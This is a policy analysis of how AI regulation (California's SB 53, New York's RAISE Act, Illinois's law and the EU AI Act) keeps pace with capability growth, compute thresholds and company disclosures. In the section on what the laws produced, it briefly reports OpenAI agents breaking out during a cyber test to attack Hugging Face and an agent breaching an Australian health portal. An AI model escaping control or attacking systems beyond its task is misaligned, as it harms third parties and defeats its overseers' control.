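The price of using AI has fallen fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The rate of decline ranged from 7-fold a year on some games to 19-fold on some mathematics. Prices fell fastest when a capability was new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold two years later.

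Other estimates range much more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly price declines of 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Prices also may not reflect costs, since AI companies may be selling at a loss. Still, even a 3-fold yearly decline would make last year's best performance affordable to many more people while a legislature was still debating it.

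Developers also need less computation than before to train a model to the same level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same test. It estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of about six each year, a faster decline than most earlier estimates.

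### How long the rules took

The table gives the main dates for four sets of rules. The EU AI Act has several rows because its parts apply at different times.

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Takes effect | Time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned uses | April 21, 2021 | June 13, 2024 | February 2, 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 21, 2021 | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2025 (enforcement from August 2, 2026) | 4 years 3 months (5 years 3 months to enforcement) |
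| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | April 21, 2021 | June 13, 2024 | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products | April 21, 2021 | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 22 months |
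| President Biden's executive order on AI | July 2023 (first announced) | October 30, 2023 | On signature | 3 months |

Much of this time passed after the rules had been written. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which like SB 53 sets safety and disclosure duties for frontier developers, in June 2025. The bill then waited six months for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, which came with an agreement to amend it, and companies got another year to prepare. The EU AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but lawmakers deliberately staggered the dates on which its provisions would apply over the following years. The latest delay to the high-risk rules came partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The EU can act quickly when it chooses to, as it did with this delay, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and negotiators agreed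 on about six months later.

It is also unclear which date to count from, since two are defensible. SB 53 was a much smaller bill in January 2025. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the transparency requirements only in July, and they became law in under three months and took effect less than six months after they were written. But Wiener had introduced SB 1047, the vetoed bill that prepared the ground for SB 53, in February 2024. Counting from then, California needed almost two years to bring the requirements into effect, about four times as long.

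The executive order was by far the fastest, but also the easiest to undo. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### The comparison in numbers

If time horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in one year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) and about a hundredfold in two.

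The middle column of the next table uses the doubling time for the period in which each law was made, because AI was improving more slowly in earlier years. The doubling time is METR's 196.5 days up to the end of 2022, 131 days for 2023 to 2025, and 3.6 months for 2026. SB 53, for example, took 359 days from introduction to taking effect. At the 131-day rate, that is 2.74 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 6.7 (2^2.74). The last column shows the growth over the same length of time at today's rate.

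| Rule and interval | Growth in time horizons at the rates of the period | Growth over the same interval at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | about 190-fold | about 2,000-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement on general-purpose models | about 11,000-fold | about 200,000-fold |
| SB 53, introduction to effect | about 7-fold | about 10-fold |
| RAISE Act, introduction to effect | about 50-fold | about 70-fold |
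| Biden's executive order, announcement to signature | about 1.7-fold | about 1.9-fold |

The European figures are very rough. Using METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days throughout would lower the 190 to about 70 and the 11,000 to about 900. The European figures also include the easy stretch that Fithian identified. The smaller figures are more reliable because there is less room for error over one year than over five.

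The table shows fairly well how much models could change during a slow legislative procedure. Suppose a legislature began today, when the leading models have a horizon of 27 hours. If it worked as fast as California did on SB 53, it would have to write rules suitable for models with a horizon of about 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. If it took as long as the EU did merely to bring its Act into force, the horizon would be 27 years of full-time work. Nobody has a test that could measure this, and there is no good reason to trust the trend that far. But the calculation does mean that the drafters couldn't sensibly describe the models they were regulating. Even the 16-month postponement of the EU's high-risk rules is long enough for the horizon to grow about 22-fold at the current rate.

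But these numbers measure how much the technology has changed, not how well the law still works. A duty to report serious incidents can still work after time horizons increase sevenfold, but a rule tied to one kind of system or one amount of computation may not.

### The draft that missed general-purpose models

The clearest case is the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only systems with a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later, the member states' governments adopted a negotiating position that mentioned general-purpose AI systems but left the Commission to work out later how the rules should apply to them. The European Parliament added specific duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and the final deal that December gave those models their own chapter.

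The EU AI Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could add a category for general-purpose models before it became law. In this case the slow procedure produced the better text. If the EU had moved at the speed of SB 53, the Act would have taken effect in the spring of 2022 without that category, and legislators would have had to reopen a finished law to add it. The slow procedure also delayed enforcement, and the EU couldn't enforce its rules on these models until more than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

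That was partly luck. If ChatGPT had come out in 2025, the same procedure would have produced a law without the chapter, only later.

### The compute threshold

The compute threshold is the better example of a rule becoming less effective after adoption. Lawmakers use training computation because a developer can estimate it before training begins and because it used to track capability reasonably well. Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and SB 53 adopted the same number almost two years later. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer.

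A fixed threshold has an obvious weakness if training keeps getting more efficient. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, a result that needs 10^26 operations today will need this much later on:

- after one year, 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations
- after two years, 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a result that once took 10^26 operations would need fewer than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 dated from October 2023, 23 months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. If the sixfold rate held over that time, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 needed only about 3 × 10^24 by the signing. At a threefold yearly gain, the requirement falls more slowly, from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 after a year.

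This may not matter if a threshold is only meant to catch the most capable models of the day. Over time, developers can match an older model's capabilities with less computation, so models of that capability fall below the threshold, while new frontier models use more computation than ever and stay above it. Many people expected the opposite problem, that thresholds would cover more and more ordinary models as computation grew.

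Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and says that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation Claude's training took.

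Whether those models fall outside SB 53 depends on which compute counts toward its threshold. The statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, says the company's figures include those later stages too. If so, the two counts are close enough to compare, and most of the 2026 Claude models aren't frontier models under California law.

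Anthropic's word "most" doesn't specify which models those are. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov makes an informed guess that some of the Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, are below the threshold and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models may well be above it. Anthropic remains a frontier developer under the law if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But SB 53's duties to publish safety information and report incidents concern frontier models, so Anthropic's disclosures about a model below the threshold would be largely voluntary. Most of the same models probably still count in Europe, where the threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of California's and the Commission can also designate models that fall below it.

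According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The claim about the incident would need confirmation from OpenAI, because the models involved were OpenAI's and McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects this change to cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors', which would be against the company's interest, though his reason is a flattering one, since he believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

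Developers generally keep the amount of computation they use for training secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates for Claude were too high. As a result, California had been enforcing a threshold for eleven months before the public learned that it missed most of a leading developer's new models. The legislature had based its rule on a quantity that only the companies knew, so outsiders could not tell that the rule was becoming less effective.

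Other triggers also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers limit themselves using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure would capture efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A law based on loss alone would therefore overlook much of what makes recent models useful and some of what makes them dangerous. A trigger based on tested capabilities would come closest to the actual concern, but somebody has to run the tests first, and developers can predict a model's scores only roughly.

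Lowering the threshold is easier. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would keep that capability covered for about 15 more months. If California amended SB 53 as quickly as it passed it, the amendment would take effect about a year after its introduction, and most of the benefit would be gone three months later.

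## What disclosure laws require and what they have produced

If developers hold facts that governments need, the obvious remedy is to require disclosure by law. California passed the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with close copies, and the EU has a stricter version. Each law tests whether compelled disclosure can narrow the transparency gap.

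California's law, SB 53, follows the "trust but verify" approach proposed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the report of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. Senator Scott Wiener, whose earlier bill, SB 1047, Newsom had vetoed, reworked SB 53 around that approach in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the state bills of that summer also left out SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers.

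Because companies have most of the technical expertise, they design and disclose their own safety practices, while public bodies check them and lawmakers learn from the results. This approach appeals to people worried about the pacing problem because a company can revise its own commitments without waiting for a legislature. John Bailey accepts this argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for AEI, a free-market think tank that is usually wary of regulation. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

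### SB 53, step by step

Almost everything in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, and the definition also excludes harms that build up through thousands of small incidents, however large the total.

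The law's full duties apply to large frontier developers, those above both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The law sets no minimum standard for any topic. For example, a developer must describe how it "approaches" using outside assessors, but one that seldom uses them could probably comply by saying so.

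Developers must review their frameworks every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. That is longer than the 27 days OpenAI took to release Astra after first warning about it. A company could, in principle, loosen its framework, release a model under the looser version and publish the change afterward, still within the deadline.

At each release, every frontier developer must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. For companies that already published system cards, the main changes are that publication is now mandatory and that a materially false statement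 about catastrophic risk is now illegal unless made reasonably and in good faith.

Developers must publish a report when they make a model available to others, unless those others are mainly evaluating it. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't require them to show it to the state.

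The periodic summaries of internal-use risks go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. They must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify what an assessment must examine or how long a summary must be. It also limits access to officials with a specific need to know. The law expressly lets the state forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The office's yearly public report doesn't have to cover them either. Legislators may therefore never see these summaries, even though they deal with the stage outsiders see least.

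### Whistleblowers and penalties

If a developer's documents leave something out, an employee may be the only person who can tell the state. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause and must report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act, so going to a newspaper isn't covered. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

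SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who works on product speed and finds something alarming would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves. That law protects reports of violations, so it is less useful when a danger breaks no rule.

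The whistleblower chapter is broader than the rest of SB 53 in one respect, though. It applies to risks from any foundation model a frontier developer makes, whereas the publishing duties apply only to models above the compute threshold. An Anthropic safety employee who reported a catastrophic risk from a Claude model below the threshold could therefore be protected, even though the company did not have to publish a framework for that model.

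The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to file or publish a required document, makes a false statement the law forbids, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. No one else can sue for this penalty, and smaller frontier developers don't face it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic, so embarrassment is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

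Legislators had considered a stronger version of the law, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, replacing it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. As a result of that last change, when it emerged that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less computation than the threshold, no California official could correct the definition without a new bill.

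### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature initially passed a tougher bill than California's. The original RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act does not require the audit or guarantee access to unredacted documents.

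The RAISE Act gives New York a dedicated office, which California lacks, inside the Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the office can make rules. Under the official text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement must name contacts and major owners and include any other information the office requires, so an active office could ask for much more than contact details.

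Several smaller changes also favor the regulator. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. The office must approve any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, and it can share those summaries with other public bodies. It can also recommend changes to the law in its yearly report. But New York's act has no whistleblower section, so California's is still the better law for employees.

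Illinois restored the audit requirement. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor must report any failure to comply and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also includes stronger internal whistleblowing duties and a ban on local AI regulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers won't have to publish frameworks under the act until the audits begin (Illinois General Assembly).

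| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | Removed before passage | Removed by amendment | From January 1, 2028 |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |
| Developers pay the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |

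An audit of this kind checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. If the framework is vague, an honest auditor may find full compliance. The audit also can't show whether a model is safe unless the framework commits the company to tests that would show it. It would still be an improvement on California's arrangement, where nobody outside the company routinely checks compliance.

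*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to some of these bills, describes how other states are preparing for third-party auditors. Two California measures passed in 2026 set up a process for writing audit standards and a registry that auditors must join. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The article compares the future auditors to the big accounting firms and argues that a single fraud can destroy a firm, as Arthur Andersen's collapse over Enron showed. But that risk may not keep auditors honest, since Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to lose and signed Enron's books anyway. Illinois developers will hire their own auditors, which creates the same temptation to please the client. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier,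 Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random. This would remove some of that temptation.

### The European version

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

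Because these duties are worded generally, the Commission arranged for independent experts to write a code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognized way to show compliance. Most of the large American developers signed that summer, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a company to send the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report on that model's risks and safeguards.

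The AI Office therefore gets a fuller document than the public does and can now use its enforcement powers to demand more. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Of the laws discussed here, the European one comes closest to "trust but verify" because it gives a public body the power to verify. But the filings are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge what the Office has learned from them.

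### What the laws have produced

Published frameworks are the most visible result, but they are weak evidence that the laws work, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53 and objected that not all companies reported consistently or in enough detail. Under the law, a company risks a penalty if it quietly withdraws or ignores its framework. This is useful, though it does more to make existing disclosures mandatory than to produce new ones.

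OpenAI's notices about Astra in August 2026 were more informative than anything SB 53 requires a developer to publish before release. The law's public reporting duty did not yet apply because OpenAI had not yet released the models outside the company.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting duty. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of agents took part. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the attack to be below the law's reporting threshold.

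The statute's text makes this understandable. A loss of control or a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) counts only if somebody is injured or killed. Another category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and involves a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test when they broke out, and nobody was hurt.

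Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had given a different explanation, that the compute threshold left the incident unregulated. The two explanations call for different amendments, a lower threshold to cover more models and a broader incident definition to cover escapes that injure nobody. Neither amendment would fix the other problem. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. Wiener wrote that bill and has an interest in defending it, but the case supports him on at least one point. A law meant to give early warning needs to cover near misses, and SB 53 mostly requires reports only after someone is injured.

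Europe's reporting duty is similarly uncertain. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the obligation depends on a single definition whose legal scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, companies have a respectable legal argument for not reporting.

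California's first yearly incident report isn't due until 2027, when the attorney general must also begin a yearly report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. Since the law covers so few companies, a report on two or three incidents would have to be very vague to keep the companies anonymous. New York's first report isn't due until January 2028.

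At least fifteen months will pass between the signing of SB 53 and its first public findings. California has shown that a legislature can move quickly on frontier AI, but not yet that the disclosed information reaches anyone who can use it to write better rules, which was the purpose of requiring disclosure. Officials may have learned more from the confidential filings than the public can see, but the statute's narrow definitions and restricted channels give reason to doubt it.

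### What "verify" would require

Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step, but say California still has to strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They also warn that early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years.

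The first two items on that list make up most of the verification in "trust but verify". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues more bluntly that companies must keep their own commitments but the state has no systematic way to find out whether they do, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stronger federal rules, so it has a reason to emphasize the flaws, but the statute supports its criticism. The emergency office reviews the incidents it hears about, but nothing in the act lets it inspect a model, question staff or demand test results.

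Mandatory disclosure lets outsiders check promises whose results are visible, such as publishing a report at release. Journalists and researchers can compare a company's framework with what it later does, and a false statement is now punishable. Outsiders can't observe internal monitoring, so they can't check promises about it this way.

States could at least pool the safety reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential reports. New York's act already permits its office to send reports to other public bodies, so this is one of the easier ways to narrow the coordination gap, though it wouldn't improve the reports themselves.

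### Whether states should be doing this at all

Federal preemption could end the state experiments. The National Law Review pointed out that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress for one "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "fifty discordant ones". It argued that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

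In his testimony to Congress, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that companies operating nationally will have to follow the strictest large state, so lawmakers in California and New York would end up making policy for everyone. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees more value in variety among state laws and describes the states as laboratories trying out different approaches.

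Thierer's argument has force against rules that dictate how a model must be built, since a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state. It is weaker against disclosure rules, because readers in Texas can use a framework published for California at no extra cost. The frontier laws also add little to the patchwork of state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* observes that their definitions and requirements are nearly identical. Most of the pending bills Thierer counted concern other matters.

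The larger problem with the White House's proposal is that it would replace the state laws without requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. It also recommends against creating a new federal rulemaking body. It calls for national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers. If Congress adopted this program alone, the government would rely on companies' cooperation for information that three states now require by law.

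Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that only a strong federal law should preempt state rules, and only those that serve the same function, such as model testing or the accreditation of evaluators. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic similarly opposes preemption unless the federal law matches or exceeds Anthropic's own proposals. OpenAI favors "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws lead to a national standard. It wants every such law to require a public framework, incident reports and independent audits.

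Other developers are less enthusiastic. Google hasn't taken an explicit position on preemption, but it proposes an industry-funded federal body under government supervision. Companies would certify their own models to this body, and auditors would at first check mainly whether each company had followed its own process. Meta's statement doesn't mention outside audits. Meta offers the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, but rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. If Meta kept its offer, officials would see a model earlier than under any of the state laws, but they would have no right to demand that access.

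SB 53 was written with a federal law in mind. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own. That federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports even if Congress preempts nothing. New York has a similar arrangement but requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

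Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, the same week that OpenAI published its own federal blueprint and the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The draft would establish a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

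The time limit is a compromise between the two camps, since states would get their powers back if federal rules proved inadequate and Congress didn't extend the ban. But at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would double ten times in three years, and states would be unable to respond to the consequences. California's legislators have already introduced bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of frontier developers, on the first day of their new session. Some of these bills could conflict with the draft.

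If Congress passed the draft early in 2027, and courts decided that disclosure duties count as regulating development, the law would preempt the states' disclosure duties at about the time of California's first public report. New York's first report and Illinois's first audit would still be a year away.

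## Scored reviews of what companies disclose

California's first incident report isn't due until 2027, so it is too early to judge the disclosure laws by their results. But several groups outside government already score what AI companies publish. The most detailed review is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have run since 2023. "Foundation model" is a broader term than "frontier model", so the index also covers companies such as IBM and the image generator Midjourney. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the fall comes from changes to the index itself, so it is weaker evidence of a widening transparency gap than it seems.

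### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies' disclosures on 100 questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computation, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

The researchers then asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using public documents. An AI agent that searched the same documents found relevant information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and an official with less time would probably miss more.

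Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could dispute them or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The first indicator covers the methods a developer uses to acquire its training data. For its o3 model, OpenAI answered with a sentence from the system card, which Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces. It says the training data was diverse, "including" public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI scored zero. The sentence names several sources, but "including" leaves the list open, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI also trained o3 on, for example, text that other models had written.

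The scoring can also be generous, since companies can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information it covers. For example, a company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

### What companies leave out

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Most frontier developers came in between: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26.

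Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that transparency depends mainly on how much a company cares about it. After all, IBM earned every available point on data and computation, where Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. But IBM also had less to lose. By its own estimate, its model cost about $10 million to build, so the details would be worth little to a company training a frontier model. Google gives a more specific reason for withholding its training compute, which is that competitors or attackers could combine the number with other published facts to work out how it builds its models. (The Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with both Google and IBM. The paper discloses them and says that they didn't affect the scores.)

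Companies are least open about training data. They earned an average of 15% of the available points on indicators covering its size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce it. They earned 25% on how people use their models and 26% on computation. The next table lists some indicators that matter to a regulator.

| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 | Frontier developers among them |
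|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, by release | 12 | All that were scored |
| Results of risk tests, by release | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| How well safeguards work | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 | None |
| Risk tests that outsiders can reproduce | 1 | None |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | None |

By release, nearly every company had published evidence that its model was capable, but fewer than a third had published evidence about its risks. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the company. The capability results are also hard to interpret, because a model scores too high if it saw the test questions during training, and no company adequately disclosed how often this happened.

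The row on computation is the most relevant to laws with compute thresholds. Only IBM and Writer, a business software company, disclosed the figure, and neither is a frontier developer.

### Did disclosure really decline?

Three editions of the index have appeared, and the method changed each time.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who prepared the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers |
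| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | The companies (7) and the researchers (6) |

The rise in 2024 was partly a result of the new method. Companies could include previously unpublished facts in their reports, and every company scored in both years did so. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) presents the improvement as a sign that the index was making companies more open, which may well be true. But companies will usually score better when they answer a questionnaire than when outsiders have to search their websites.

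Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and 9 were unchanged. The researchers deliberately made some of them harder to meet. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the change in criteria when it announced the fall, but people can easily leave this out when they quote the two averages.

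The set of companies scored also changed. Five from the 2024 edition dropped out, including Microsoft and Stability AI. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points and pulled the overall average down.

Nine companies appear in both editions, which allows a fairer comparison. Their average score fell by about 6 points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole, so about two-thirds of the overall decline came from changes in which companies were scored. Among the nine, IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them, and the other seven lost roughly 100 in total.

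That isn't much comfort to anyone interested in frontier developers, because the two companies that improved don't train frontier models. Four frontier developers have been in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Average | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

(The paper gives two different 2025 scores for some companies. The table uses the ones that add up to the paper's overall average.)

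These four companies lost an average of 13.5 points in a year, and Meta accounts for more than half of their combined loss. Harder questions must explain some of the drop, but how much is hard to tell. Comparing scores on only the nine unchanged indicators would be the cleanest test. Wan and colleagues don't give those scores, but they do give examples of what companies stopped disclosing.

Some of their examples show a clear loss of transparency. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It described in some detail how it caught and punished misuse of GPT-4 but published much less on the subject for o3. Meta released a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

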